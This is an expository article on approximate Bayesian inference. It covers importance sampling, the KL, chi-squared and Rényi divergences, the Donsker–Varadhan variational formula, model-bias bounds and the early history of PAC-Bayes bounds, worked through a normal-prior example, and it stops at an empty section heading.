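# Change-of-measure inequalities and the error of approximate Bayesian inference

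## What approximate Bayesian inference computes and where its errors come from

Bayesian inference is an approach to statistics that uses probability to describe uncertainty about unknown quantities. A statistician starts with a probability distribution over the unknowns, the prior, and combines it with data through Bayes' rule to obtain a second distribution, the posterior. Most of the results the statistician reports, such as estimates, error bars and forecasts, are averages under the posterior. These averages are integrals, and few of them have an exact formula. Approximate Bayesian inference is a set of methods for approximating them.

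Judging such a method usually means comparing two distributions. A computer can draw samples from one of them, often the prior, but the statistician wants averages under the other. A change-of-measure inequality bounds an average under the second distribution using a quantity computed under the first and a penalty that grows with the difference between them. Information theory has several measures of that difference, and they can give very different values for the same pair of distributions.

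### Prior, posterior and evidence

Write θ for the unknown parameter and n for the number of observations. The statistician fixes the prior P before seeing the data. The likelihood L(θ) is the probability, or probability density, that the model gives to the observed data when the parameter equals θ. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the result so that it integrates to one:

$$Q(d\theta) = \frac{L(\theta)\,P(d\theta)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \int L(\theta)\,P(d\theta).$$

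Here Q is the posterior, and Z, the average of the likelihood under the prior, is the evidence or marginal likelihood. The posterior average of a function f is $Q(f) = \int f\,dQ$. If f(θ) = θ, this is the posterior mean. If f is 1 on some interval and 0 elsewhere, it is the posterior probability of that interval. If f(θ) is the probability of the next observation given θ, Q(f) is the forecast probability of that observation.

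A small example in which every integral has a closed form illustrates these quantities. The prior is N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The data are 24 observations, each normal with unknown mean θ and variance 1, and they sum to 25. As a function of θ, the likelihood is proportional to exp(25θ − 12θ²) and the prior density to exp(−θ²/2), so their product is proportional to exp(−12.5(θ − 1)²). The posterior is therefore N(1, 0.04). The data have moved the mean from 0 to 1 and reduced the standard deviation from 1 to 0.2.

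### Why the integrals rarely have a formula

The example works because a normal prior times a normal likelihood is again normal. Such a pair is called conjugate, and only a handful of conjugate families exist (González, Elvira and Míguez, 2026, *Importance Sampling for Bayesian Inference*). Even with a conjugate pair, posterior probabilities can be hard to compute. *Computing Bayes* (Martin, Frazier and Robert, 2022) describes how Thomas Bayes, whose essay reached the Royal Society in 1763, had an exact posterior density for the success probability of a repeated trial but could not compute the chance that this probability lay between two limits. For large counts he used upper and lower bounds instead. In 1774 Laplace replaced the integrand with a normal curve centred on its peak, which is accurate when n is large.

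If a model has K yes-or-no parameters, the evidence is a sum over 2^K configurations. At K = 100 the sum has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ terms, and a machine adding a billion terms per second would need about forty trillion years to compute it. *Program Analysis of Probabilistic Programs* (2022) adds that computing a posterior average would still require an infeasible sum even if the evidence were known.

Some models have structure that shortens the sum, but a method that works for all models is unlikely to exist. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) reviews the proofs for Bayesian networks, which build a joint distribution from tables of conditional probabilities. Cooper showed in 1990 that exact inference in these networks is NP-hard, because a network can encode a logical satisfiability problem. In 1993, Dagum and Luby showed that approximating a conditional probability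 is also NP-hard. Both results concern the worst case, and Dagum and Luby also found a polynomial-time algorithm for networks whose conditional probabilities are not too extreme.

### Drawing from one distribution to average under another

Importance sampling rests on an identity. If dQ/dP(θ) denotes the density ratio, meaning how much more probability Q gives to the neighbourhood of θ than P does, then

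$$Q(f) = \int f(\theta)\,\frac{dQ}{dP}(\theta)\,P(d\theta).$$

So one can draw θ₁, …, θ_N from P, the reference distribution or proposal, and average f(θᵢ) weighted by the density ratio. This plain estimator is unbiased. It also needs the ratio itself, which for a posterior against its prior equals L(θ)/Z, and Z is usually the missing number. The self-normalised form gets round this by dividing by the sum of the weights:

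$$\hat Q(f) = \frac{\sum_i f(\theta_i)\,L(\theta_i)}{\sum_i L(\theta_i)}.$$

Any unknown constant cancels in the ratio. A ratio of two random averages is generally biased, but Coste and Goldman (2026) note in *The Wasserstein Cost of Importance Sampling* that it still converges to the right value, since the law of large numbers applies to the numerator and denominator separately.

In the running example the density ratio is 5 exp(θ²/2 − 12.5(θ − 1)²). It peaks at 8.4 near θ = 1.04 and is about 0.00002 at θ = 0, where the prior density is highest. Only about 19% of prior draws fall between 0.6 and 1.4, which holds 95% of the posterior, and the remaining draws contribute very little. An analyst may choose a better proposal than the prior. González and colleagues show that any such choice is equivalent to standard importance sampling in a modified model, with the proposal as the prior and an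 adjusted likelihood.

Markov chain Monte Carlo produces a sequence of dependent draws whose long-run distribution is the posterior. It goes back to a 1953 paper by Metropolis and four co-authors on systems of interacting particles. The evidence cancels here too, but Huggins, Kasprzak and colleagues (2020) point out in *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds* that the method's guarantees are typically asymptotic in running time.

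### Measuring the difference between two distributions

Write w for the density ratio dQ/dP. The usual measures of difference all come from averaging some function of w.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, or relative entropy, is the average of ln w under Q:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \int \ln w \; dQ.$$

Its unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. The chi-squared divergence is the average of w² under P, minus one. Since w averages to one under P, this is exactly the variance of the importance weights. The Rényi divergence of order α is

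$$D_\alpha(Q\|P) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\,\ln \int w^{\alpha}\,dP.$$

van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, collect its properties. It tends to KL as α tends to 1, equals the logarithm of one plus chi-squared at α = 2, and becomes the logarithm of the largest value of w as α goes to infinity. It never decreases as α grows, because higher powers give more influence to rare points where w is huge. Total variation is the largest gap between the probabilities that Q and P give to the same event, so it lies between 0 and 1. (van Erven and Harremoës use a version twice as large.) KL, chi-squared and total variation are all f-divergences, averages under P of a convex function of w that vanishes at w = 1. The functions are w ln w, (w − 1)² and |w − 1|/2.

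For a normal posterior with mean m and variance s² against the prior N(0, 1), the KL divergence is ½(m² + s² − 1 − ln s²). With m = 1 and s² = 0.04, the shift of the mean contributes 0.50 nats and the narrowing 1.13, which makes KL(posterior‖prior) = 1.63 nats. For chi-squared, Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020), in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*, give a formula for normal distributions in any dimension. In this case it reads

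$$1+\chi^2 = \frac{1}{\sqrt{(2-s^2)\,s^2}}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{m^2}{2-s^2}\right) = 3.571 \times 1.666 = 5.95.$$

Exponentiating the KL divergence gives 5.10, a little less than 5.95, as the ordering of the Rényi family requires. Swapping the roles of prior and posterior changes the picture far more:

| Measure | Target posterior, reference prior | Target prior, reference posterior |
|---|---|---|
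| KL divergence (nats) | 1.63 | 22.89 |
| One plus chi-squared | 5.95 | infinite |
| Rényi divergence, order 2 (nats) | 1.78 | infinite |
| Largest density ratio | 8.42 | infinite |
| Total variation | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Only total variation is symmetric. A typical posterior draw, near θ = 1, is an unremarkable value under the prior, but a typical prior draw, near 0, is five posterior standard deviations from the posterior mean. The second column averages over such points. Posterior draws used to estimate prior averages would almost never land where most of the prior's mass lies, and the few that did would have enormous weights. The formula of Sanz-Alonso and Wang is finite only when twice the reference variance exceeds the target variance. Here twice the reference variance is 0.08 and the target variance is 1, so the result is infinite.

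### Variational approximation and the direction of KL

Variational inference avoids sampling from the posterior altogether. The analyst picks a family of convenient distributions, for instance normals with independent coordinates, and searches it for the member R closest to the posterior Q. The usual criterion is KL(R‖Q), with the substitute in the first position. The reason is convenience, as the expansion

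$$\mathrm{KL}(R\|Q) = \mathrm{KL}(R\|P) - \int \ln L \; dR + \ln Z$$

makes plain. The averages are under R, which is easy to sample, and the unknown evidence enters only as a constant that does not affect the search. The first two terms with their signs reversed form the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Since KL is never negative, the ELBO cannot exceed ln Z.

Choosing to minimise KL(R‖Q) for convenience affects the resulting approximation. This divergence is large when R puts mass where the posterior has almost none, but leaving out part of the posterior increases it comparatively little. If the posterior has two separated peaks, a single normal fitted this way tends to fit only one of them. Minimising KL(Q‖R) instead forces R to cover both, and the best normal then matches the posterior's mean and covariance, even if that puts its centre in the empty region between the peaks. *Machine Learning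 for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) calls these behaviours mode-seeking and mean-seeking.

The direction of the KL divergence matters for posteriors with a single peak too. Suppose two parameters are jointly normal under the posterior, each with variance 1, with correlation 0.9, and we approximate them by independent normals. Minimising KL(R‖Q) gives each parameter a variance of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, so the reported standard deviation is 0.44 instead of 1. Minimising KL(Q‖R) gets both variances right but spreads the joint distribution too widely, with a covariance determinant of 1 instead of 0.19. Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul (2024), in *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification*, prove that if the posterior's coordinates are correlated, an approximation with independent coordinates can match the variances, the precisions (the diagonal of the inverse covariance)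 or the determinant, but only one of the three. The better direction therefore depends on what the analyst wants to report.

### Four sources of error

An analyst who draws samples from a variational substitute and uses them to make a forecast can be wrong in four separate ways.

Integration error is the gap between an average computed from N draws and the exact posterior average. In the running example, the posterior probability that θ exceeds 1 is exactly one half. A self-normalised estimate from 10,000 prior draws is typically off by about 0.012, and quadrupling the number of draws would halve that error. Martin, Frazier and Robert (2021), in *Approximating Bayes in the 21st Century*, explain that the literature calls such simulation methods "exact" because enough draws make this error arbitrarily small, although in a hard problem it can remain sizeable at any N that is practical to compute.

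Approximation error is the gap between the substitute and the exact posterior. Extra draws do not reduce it. In the correlated example, the substitute that minimises KL(R‖Q) has a variance of 0.19 however many draws the analyst takes. A small KL divergence does not rule out a large error in the variance either. Huggins and colleagues use a standard normal as the substitute for a heavy-tailed posterior (a Student t distribution) and keep KL(R‖Q) below 0.12 nats while the posterior's variance grows without limit. Tails that contain little probability barely affect this divergence, but the variance depends heavily on them.

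Generalisation error is the gap between the loss on the observed data and the loss on new data, and even an exact posterior has it. In the running example, with squared error as the loss, each observation has weight 1/25 in the posterior mean, so the posterior fits the 24 observations better than it will fit a new one. Averaged over data sets, the gap is 2/25 = 0.08 whatever the true mean, compared with a loss of 1 from the noise alone. More data would reduce this gap, but more computation would not.

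Model error arises when the distribution that produced the data lies outside the model. If the 24 observations really had variance 4, the posterior variance would still be 0.04, because in this model it depends only on the number of observations. But the sample mean would have variance 4/24, or a standard deviation of 0.41, about twice the posterior standard deviation of 0.2. Collecting more data shrinks both standard deviations, but their ratio stays at about two. One response is tempering, which raises the likelihood to a power below one to keep the posterior wider. The 2021 review by Martin and colleagues listed how approximate methods behave when the model is wrong among the questions most in need of attention.

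Integration and approximation error come from not computing the exact posterior, while the other two errors concern the posterior itself. If the noise variance is wrong, the posterior probability that θ exceeds 1 is misleading, however precisely it is estimated.

### Finite-sample and asymptotic guarantees

Under an asymptotic guarantee, the error vanishes or takes a certain shape as some count goes to infinity. A finite-sample guarantee bounds the error at each value of the count, with explicit constants. The two counts here are the number of observations n, which is usually fixed before computing starts, and the number of draws N, which the analyst can increase by computing for longer. Laplace's normal approximation has an asymptotic guarantee in n, and increasing N does not improve the approximation.

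Importance sampling has guarantees of both sorts in N. By the central limit theorem, the error of the self-normalised estimate is roughly normal for large N, with variance $\frac{1}{N}\int w^2\,(f-Q(f))^2\,dP$. When f is the indicator of θ > 1, (f − ½)² equals ¼ everywhere, so the variance is 5.95/(4N). At N = 10,000 this gives the standard error of 0.012 above. The theorem doesn't establish whether 10,000 draws are enough for the error to be close to normal.

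Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues (2015), in *Importance Sampling*, prove that for every N and every function f with values between −1 and 1, the mean squared error is at most 4(1 + χ²)/N. In the example, with N = 10,000, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.049, four times the asymptotic figure. This bound is looser, but it covers all such functions and doesn't require judging whether N is large enough. It can be uninformative when N is small. At N = 5 the bound is 4.8, but the squared error can never exceed 4, since the estimate and the true average both lie between −1 and 1.

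That bound concerns the average error over repeated sets of draws. Other finite-sample guarantees, particularly those about generalisation, hold with probability at least 1 − δ over the random data. With δ = 0.05, for example, the bound may fail on at most one data set in twenty, and the guarantee does not identify which one.

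## The variational formula for relative entropy, 1951 to 1988

The finite-sample bound for importance sampling above uses the chi-squared divergence. Many other guarantees use the KL divergence instead, and most of those come from one inequality. Write $E_P[\varphi]$ and $E_Q[\varphi]$ for the averages of a function φ under the reference distribution P and the target Q. Then, for every Q,

$$E_Q[\varphi] \le \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln E_P[e^{\varphi}].$$

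Q enters the right-hand side only through its KL divergence from P. An analyst who can compute or bound the average of $e^\varphi$ under P therefore has a bound on $E_Q[\varphi]$ for every Q at once. For each φ there are also distributions Q that bring the two sides as close together as one likes, which gives the variational formula

$$\ln E_P[e^{\varphi}] = \sup_Q \big\{ E_Q[\varphi] - \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) \big\},$$

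where sup, the supremum, is the least upper bound over all Q with finite KL divergence from P.

### Origins in statistics, physics and probability

Before relative entropy had a name, Abraham Wald used it in his work on sequential testing in the 1940s, and Harold Jeffreys introduced the symmetric sum KL(Q‖P) + KL(P‖Q) in 1946, according to *Lectures on Entropy. Part I* (2018). In *On information and sufficiency* (1951), Kullback and Leibler extended Claude Shannon's definition of information to general probability distributions and used it to measure how hard it is to tell two populations apart from a sample. They showed that no statistical operation on the sample increases this information, and that an operation preserves all of it only if it keeps a sufficient statistic, a summary that retains everything in the sample relevant to which population it came from.

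Physicists already had a version of the variational formula. In 1902 J. Willard Gibbs proved that, for a system with energy V at temperature T, the distribution proportional to exp(−V/T) minimises the average energy minus T times the entropy. The minimum is the free energy, F = E − TS. Setting φ = −V/T in the variational formula and multiplying by −T gives Gibbs's result with KL(Q‖P) in place of minus the entropy. *Partitioning a macroscopic system into independent subsystems* (2017) describes the formula as a measure-theoretic generalisation of the Gibbs relation.

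Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, credits Kullback with the variational formula for finitely many parameter values and Monroe Donsker and S. R. Srinivasa Varadhan with the general case. Donsker and Varadhan (1975), in *Asymptotic evaluation of certain Markov process expectations for large time*, studied random processes whose next step depends only on the present state, rather than statistics. The average of the exponential of a quantity accumulated along such a process grows or shrinks at an exponential rate. Like the variational formula, that rate is a supremum of an average minus an entropy term.

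### The proof

The proof needs the fact that KL divergence is never negative. Let w be the density ratio dQ/dP. Since ln x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x, with equality only at x = 1,

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = -E_Q\!\left[\ln \tfrac{1}{w}\right] \ge E_Q\!\left[1-\tfrac{1}{w}\right] = 1 - P(w>0) \ge 0.$$

The divergence is zero only if w = 1 almost everywhere, which means Q = P. This is Gibbs's inequality.

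Now take a function φ for which $E_P[e^\varphi]$ is finite and reweight P by $e^\varphi$:

$$P_\varphi(d\theta) = \frac{e^{\varphi(\theta)}\,P(d\theta)}{E_P[e^{\varphi}]}.$$

The logarithm of dQ/dP_φ equals ln(dQ/dP) − φ + ln $E_P[e^\varphi]$. Averaging it under Q gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P_\varphi) = \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) - E_Q[\varphi] + \ln E_P[e^{\varphi}].$$

The left side is at least zero, which proves the inequality. Equality holds exactly when Q is the reweighted distribution P_φ.

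When φ is unbounded, its average under P_φ can be infinite. Suppose P has a density proportional to 1/(x² ln² x) for x above 2, and φ = ln x. Then $E_P[e^\varphi]$ is finite, but the average of φ under P_φ and KL(P_φ‖P) are both infinite, so their difference is undefined. Restricting P to the region where φ is at most K and reweighting it there gives a distribution for which this difference equals the logarithm of the part of $E_P[e^\varphi]$ from that region, which rises to the full value as K grows. The formula therefore still holds, but no Q attains the supremum. *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (2026) rules this case out by requiring that the average of |φ|e^φ under P be finite.

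If Q is fixed instead, the supremum of $E_Q[\varphi] - \ln E_P[e^\varphi]$ over functions φ is KL(Q‖P), and φ = ln(dQ/dP) attains it. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) uses the name Donsker–Varadhan only for this version and calls the supremum over distributions the Gibbs variational principle. Most of the literature calls both Donsker–Varadhan.

Csiszár (1975), in *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*, worked with a general form of the identity and drew a geometric conclusion from it. If Q gives φ the same average as P_φ does, then

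$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P_\varphi) + \mathrm{KL}(P_\varphi\|P).$$

This identity resembles Pythagoras' theorem, with KL divergence as the squared length. P_φ is therefore closer to P than any other distribution with the same average of φ. In the running example, with prior N(0, 1) and posterior N(1, 0.04), take φ(θ) = θ. Reweighting the prior by $e^\theta$ gives N(1, 1), which has the same mean as the posterior. The 1.63 nats between posterior and prior then split into 0.50 nats from the prior to N(1, 1) and 1.13 nats from there to the posterior. These are the same shift and narrowing terms as before. Csiszár warned against relying too much on the geometry, and gave an example with infinitely many constraints in which the identity fails.

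### Bounding an average

The inequality becomes useful once the analyst has a bound on $E_P[e^\varphi]$. A function φ is sub-Gaussian under P, with parameter σ², if for every real λ

$$E_P\!\left[e^{\lambda(\varphi - E_P[\varphi])}\right] \le e^{\lambda^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

A normal variable with variance σ² satisfies this with equality, so the condition amounts to tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. Applying the inequality to λ(φ − $E_P[\varphi]$) with λ > 0 and dividing by λ gives

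$$E_Q[\varphi] - E_P[\varphi] \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The right side is smallest at λ = √(2KL)/σ. Negative values of λ give the same bound in the other direction, so

$$\big|E_Q[\varphi] - E_P[\varphi]\big| \le \sqrt{2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)}.$$

For the posterior mean in the running example, φ(θ) = θ and σ² = 1, so the bound is √(2 × 1.629) = 1.81. The mean actually moved by 1. The bound is loose because the posterior is also narrower than the prior. Only 0.50 of the 1.63 nats comes from the shift in the mean, but the bound allows for a Q whose entire divergence comes from such a shift. For N(1, 1), which is the prior shifted without narrowing, the KL divergence is 0.50 and the bound is exactly 1.

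By a lemma of Wassily Hoeffding, any function with values between a and b is sub-Gaussian under every P, with σ = (b − a)/2. The bound is then (b − a)√(KL/2). For the indicator of an event, it becomes Pinsker's inequality, which limits the difference between the event's probabilities under P and Q to at most √(KL/2). In the example, this limit is 0.90 and the true total variation is 0.77. The inequality is uninformative once the KL divergence exceeds 2 nats, because √(KL/2) is then above 1.

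KL(Q‖P) bounds averages under its first argument, Q, in terms of exponential averages under P. In the heavy-tailed example of Huggins and colleagues, a small KL(R‖Q) did not limit the variance of the posterior Q because that divergence bounds averages under the substitute R. A small KL(Q‖R) would have limited the variance. If R is N(0, 1), the average of exp(θ²/4) under R is √2, so the average of θ² under Q is at most 4 KL(Q‖R) + 1.39.

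### Bounding the probability of an event

Pinsker's inequality is a poor tool for rare events. An event E of prior probability e⁻¹⁰, about 0.00005, could by that bound have posterior probability 0.90. A better choice of φ is c for θ in E and 0 elsewhere, with c > 0. Its exponential average under P is 1 + P(E)(eᶜ − 1), so

$$Q(E) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln\!\big(1 + P(E)(e^c - 1)\big)}{c}.$$

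Setting eᶜ = 1 + 1/P(E) turns the logarithm into ln 2, which gives

$$Q(E) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln 2}{\ln\!\big(1 + 1/P(E)\big)}.$$

In the running example, an event with prior probability e⁻¹⁰ has posterior probability at most (1.63 + 0.69)/10 = 0.23. The inequality also gives a lower bound on the KL divergence needed to make a rare event likely. Raising this event's probability to one half requires a divergence of at least 5 − 0.69 = 4.31 nats.

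Liu, Fan and Gündüz (2026), in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure*, derive the version with free c differently, with an argument close to the 1951 result that processing a sample cannot increase its information. They reduce θ to whether it lies in E and use the fact that the KL divergence between the two resulting distributions cannot exceed KL(Q‖P). No bound based only on P(E) and KL(Q‖P) can be tighter than this inequality. Solving it numerically gives 0.215 here, so the convenient choice of c loosens the bound only slightly.

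Even the bound of 0.215 is far above the actual posterior probability of E. The posterior's density ratio never exceeds 8.42, so no event of prior probability e⁻¹⁰ can have posterior probability above 0.0004. The bound is loose because it must hold for every distribution 1.63 nats from the prior. One of these puts 21.5% of its mass on E, where its density ratio is about 4,700, and spreads the rest in proportion to the prior. Its divergence is still only 1.63 nats because KL averages the logarithm of the ratio, and the logarithm of 4,700 is about 8.5. Analysts who know more about the size of the density ratio can use similar bounds built on other divergences.

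### Bayes' rule as a minimisation

If φ is the log-likelihood, $E_P[e^\varphi]$ is the evidence Z and the reweighted distribution is the posterior Q. For any distribution R over the parameter, the identity from the proof becomes

$$-E_R[\ln L] + \mathrm{KL}(R\|P) = -\ln Z + \mathrm{KL}(R\|Q).$$

The average negative log-likelihood under R plus the KL divergence of R from the prior is minus the ELBO. The minimum of this sum over all R is −ln Z, and only the posterior Q attains it. The econometrician Arnold Zellner presented this in 1988 as a result about information processing. He counted the prior and the likelihood as input and the posterior and the evidence as output, and looked for the rule that minimises the output information minus the input information. That difference is KL(R‖Q), which is zero for Bayes' rule and positive for every other rule.

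In the running example the log-likelihood, measured from its value at θ = 0, is 25θ − 12θ². The table compares four candidates for R. The last column, fit minus KL divergence, is the quantity to maximise.

| Distribution R | Average log-likelihood | KL from the prior | Fit minus KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, 1), the prior | −12.00 | 0 | −12.00 |
| N(1, 1) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| N(1, 0.04), the posterior | 12.52 | 1.63 | 10.89 |
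| N(1.04, 0.01) | 12.90 | 2.35 | 10.55 |

The last candidate, centred on the sample mean and narrower than the posterior, fits the data better than the posterior does, by 0.38 nats. But its KL divergence from the prior is 0.72 nats larger, so it scores 0.34 nats lower overall, a difference equal to its KL divergence from the posterior.

Changing one part of the minimisation gives other well-known distributions. If the likelihood is tempered, the minimiser is the tempered posterior, as Alquier and Ridgway (2017) show with the same formula in *Concentration of tempered posteriors and of their variational approximations*. If another loss replaces the negative log-likelihood, the minimiser is the Gibbs posterior, which also minimises a bound on the loss on new data. If R is restricted to a tractable family, the minimiser is the variational approximation.

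Replacing the KL term itself is a more drastic step. KL(R‖P) is infinite whenever R gives mass to a region where the prior has none, so no amount of data can move a Bayesian posterior into such a region. Mildner, Giampouras and Damoulas (2025), in *Rates of Convergence of Generalised Variational Inference Posteriors under Prior Misspecification*, study replacing the KL term with a bounded divergence, such as total variation. Under their assumptions on the loss and the family of candidates, the resulting posterior concentrates around the parameters with the smallest loss, regardless of the prior, at a rate just slower than 1/n. The analyst gives up Bayes' rule, and therefore the protection that a good prior offers against fitting noise.

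### KL divergence as a code length

In Shannon's theory of coding, the KL term KL(Q‖P) is the average number of extra bits used when draws from Q are coded with a code built for P. The best code for symbols drawn from P gives a symbol of probability p a codeword of about log₂(1/p) bits. Take three symbols with probabilities ¼, ¼ and ½ under P, so that their codewords have 2, 2 and 1 bits. If the symbols instead come from Q, with probabilities ½, ¼ and ¼, the average length is 1.75 bits, while a code built for Q would average 1.5. The difference of 0.25 bits is KL(Q‖P).

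A continuous parameter seems to break this reading, because a real number takes infinitely many digits to write down. Suppose a sender transmits θ, rounded to precision ε, with a code based on the prior density p, and then the data with a code based on L(θ). Sending θ costs ln(1/(p(θ)ε)) nats, which grows without limit as ε shrinks. Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp dealt with this in 1993, in work on limiting the information in a neural network's weights, through what is now the bits-back argument:

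1. The sender uses a stream of random-looking bits, which can be part of another message, to pick θ from Q.
2. The sender transmits that θ under the prior's code, and then the data given θ.
3. The receiver, who now has the data, runs the same algorithm to reconstruct Q, and works out which random bits led to that θ.

The receiver gets those bits without further transmission, so the sender may subtract them from the message length. They amount to ln(1/(q(θ)ε)) nats, where q is the density of Q. The precision cancels, and the average net length is KL(Q‖P) − E_Q[ln L], which is Zellner's objective. With ε = 0.001 in the running example, sending θ takes 8.35 nats on average and the receiver recovers 6.72, leaving 1.63. At ten times the precision, both numbers rise by 2.30 and the difference stays the same. So it takes a net 1.63 nats, or 2.35 bits, to describe a parameter value as precisely as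 the posterior does to a receiver who knows only the prior. The subtraction is valid only if there is another message to send, since otherwise the recovered bits are useless to the receiver.

### How far off a wrong model can be

Zellner's result and the coding argument concern a prior and a posterior, but the inequality applies to any two distributions. Let P be a fitted model and Q the unknown distribution that a better model would have, and let f be a quantity the modeller wants to average, such as a failure indicator. For any c > 0,

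$$E_Q[f] - E_P[f] \le \frac{1}{c}\Big\{\ln E_P\big[e^{c(f-E_P[f])}\big] + \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\Big\}.$$

Paul Dupuis and others had used the minimum over c as a bound on model bias. Gourgoulias, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2017), in *How biased is your model?*, proved that it is the best possible. Among all distributions within a given KL divergence of P, the worst one is P reweighted by $e^{cf}$, and it meets the bound exactly. (If f is bounded and the allowed divergence is large, the bound levels off at the largest value f can take.)

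When the divergence is small, the bound is close to √(2 Var_P(f) KL), so only the variance of f matters. At larger divergences, the tails of f also matter. For example, if the baseline is exponential with mean 1 and variance 1, and the divergence is 0.5 nats, the true mean can be as high as 2.36, a shift of 1.36. With a normal baseline of the same variance, the shift could be at most 1. The square-root formula would therefore understate the possible error for the exponential distribution, which is not sub-Gaussian.

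Computing the bound requires exponential averages under P, and sample estimates of these become very noisy as c grows. Gourgoulias and colleagues therefore replace the averages with standard upper limits, which require only the range of f, its range and mean, or its mean, its variance and an upper limit on f. Knowing less about f makes the interval wider. For functions with range b − a they give (b − a)√(2KL), but carrying out the minimisation yields half of that, the (b − a)√(KL/2) found above.

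In their battery example, they fit a Weibull distribution, a standard model for lifetimes, to the failure times of twelve lithium cells. They then ask how far the probability of failure by a given time could be from the fitted value if the true distribution lies within 0.1 nats of the fit. At the fitted median lifetime, where the model's failure probability is 0.5, the true probability could be as low as 0.28 or as high as 0.72. Cutting the tolerance to 0.01 nats narrows the range to between 0.43 and 0.57. The tenfold reduction in divergence shrinks the maximum error by a factor of about three because the error scales roughly with the square root of the divergence.

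The method also gives useful bounds for large samples, where Pinsker's inequality does not. The KL divergence between the joint distributions of n independent observations is n times the divergence for one. Suppose f lies between 0 and 1 and each observation contributes 0.01 nats. Applied directly to the sample average of f, Pinsker's inequality bounds the error by 0.71 at n = 100 and by 7.1 at n = 10,000, which is useless because the error cannot exceed 1. But the sub-Gaussian parameter of an average falls as 1/n, which cancels the growth of the divergence, so the bound stays at 0.07 for every n. Gourgoulias and colleagues apply the same idea to the Ising model, a chain of interacting spins. A local defect changes the KL divergence by an amount that does not grow with the length of the chain, so neither does the error bound for the average of a few neighbouring spins.

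The weakness is that the modeller has to assume the divergence. It can't be estimated by plugging in the data, because the twelve observed failure times form a discrete distribution, whose KL divergence from any continuous model is infinite. The battery intervals hold for every alternative within 0.1 nats, but data from the twelve cells alone cannot show that the true lifetime distribution is within that limit.

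## PAC-Bayes bounds for posteriors chosen after seeing the data, from 1997

In the battery example, the modeller had to assume a value for the KL divergence because one of the two distributions was unknown. An analyst who has computed a posterior knows both distributions and can calculate KL(posterior‖prior), but does not know how well the posterior will do on new data. A PAC-Bayes bound gives an upper limit on the loss on new data, using the loss on the observed data, the KL divergence from the prior and the number of observations. The limit fails with probability at most δ. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a term that goes back to Leslie Valiant in 1984.

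### Choosing and judging with the same data

Suppose the loss of a parameter value θ on one observation lies between 0 and 1. It could be 1 for a wrong forecast and 0 for a right one. Write r(θ) for the average loss on the n observations (the empirical loss) and R(θ) for the expected loss on a new observation. If the observations are independent draws from one distribution, Hoeffding's inequality applies to any θ that the analyst fixed before seeing them. With probability at least 1 − δ,

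$$R(\theta) \le r(\theta) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.039.

The guarantee no longer holds if the data determine θ. If a million rules each guess yes-or-no labels at random, every rule has an expected loss of 0.5. On 1,000 observations, the lowest empirical loss among them will typically be about 0.42. Adding 0.039 gives 0.46, which is below the expected loss. Hoeffding's inequality is correct for each rule separately, but the analyst has used the data to pick a rule whose bound fails.

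The union bound is the usual repair for a finite list of M rules. If each rule's inequality fails with probability at most δ/M, the chance that any fails is at most δ. The margin then contains ln(M/δ) instead of ln(1/δ). For a million rules the margin is 0.092, and the limit for the luckiest rule rises to 0.51. But a model with even one real-valued parameter has infinitely many candidates, so ln M is infinite. Alquier presents PAC-Bayes bounds as a generalisation of the union bound that removes the restriction to finite lists.

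### From a weighted list to a KL divergence

The union bound can give candidates different weights. In early work by John Shawe-Taylor, Robert Williamson and colleagues, the analyst sorts classification rules into nested classes of growing complexity and gives class k a probability p_k before seeing the data. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* reports that the resulting bound for a rule in class k contains the term ln(1/p_k)/n. The analyst can therefore search every class, and this term is small if the chosen rule comes from a class that was given a high probability. Shawe-Taylor and Williamson's 1997 paper and David McAllester's 1998 paper are the usual starting points of the field.

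McAllester's first step was to weight single candidates instead of classes. Let P be a prior on a countable set, and let the inequality for θ fail with probability at most δP(θ). These allowances add up to δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ every θ satisfies

$$R(\theta) \le r(\theta) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(\theta)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

As in the coding argument above, ln(1/P(θ)) is a codeword length, so a candidate with a short description needs a smaller margin.

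In 1999 he replaced the single candidate by a distribution Q over candidates, which the analyst may choose after seeing the data. The losses become averages $E_Q[r]$ and $E_Q[R]$, and KL(Q‖P) takes the place of ln(1/P(θ)). If Q puts all its mass on one θ in a countable set, the KL divergence equals ln(1/P(θ)) again. The new version also works for continuous parameters. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives the 1999 margin with its original constants:

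$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln(1/\delta) + \tfrac52 \ln n + 8}{2n-1}}.$$

John Langford and Matthias Seeger then changed how the bound measures the gap between the two losses. They used the KL divergence between two yes-or-no variables with probabilities q and p,

$$\mathrm{kl}(q\|p) = q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p},$$

which is much more sensitive than a plain difference when the losses are small. In 2004 Andreas Maurer reduced the logarithmic term. Olivier Catoni's 2007 monograph gave bounds that are simple enough in Q for the analyst to find the best posterior by formula.

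### The theorem and its proof

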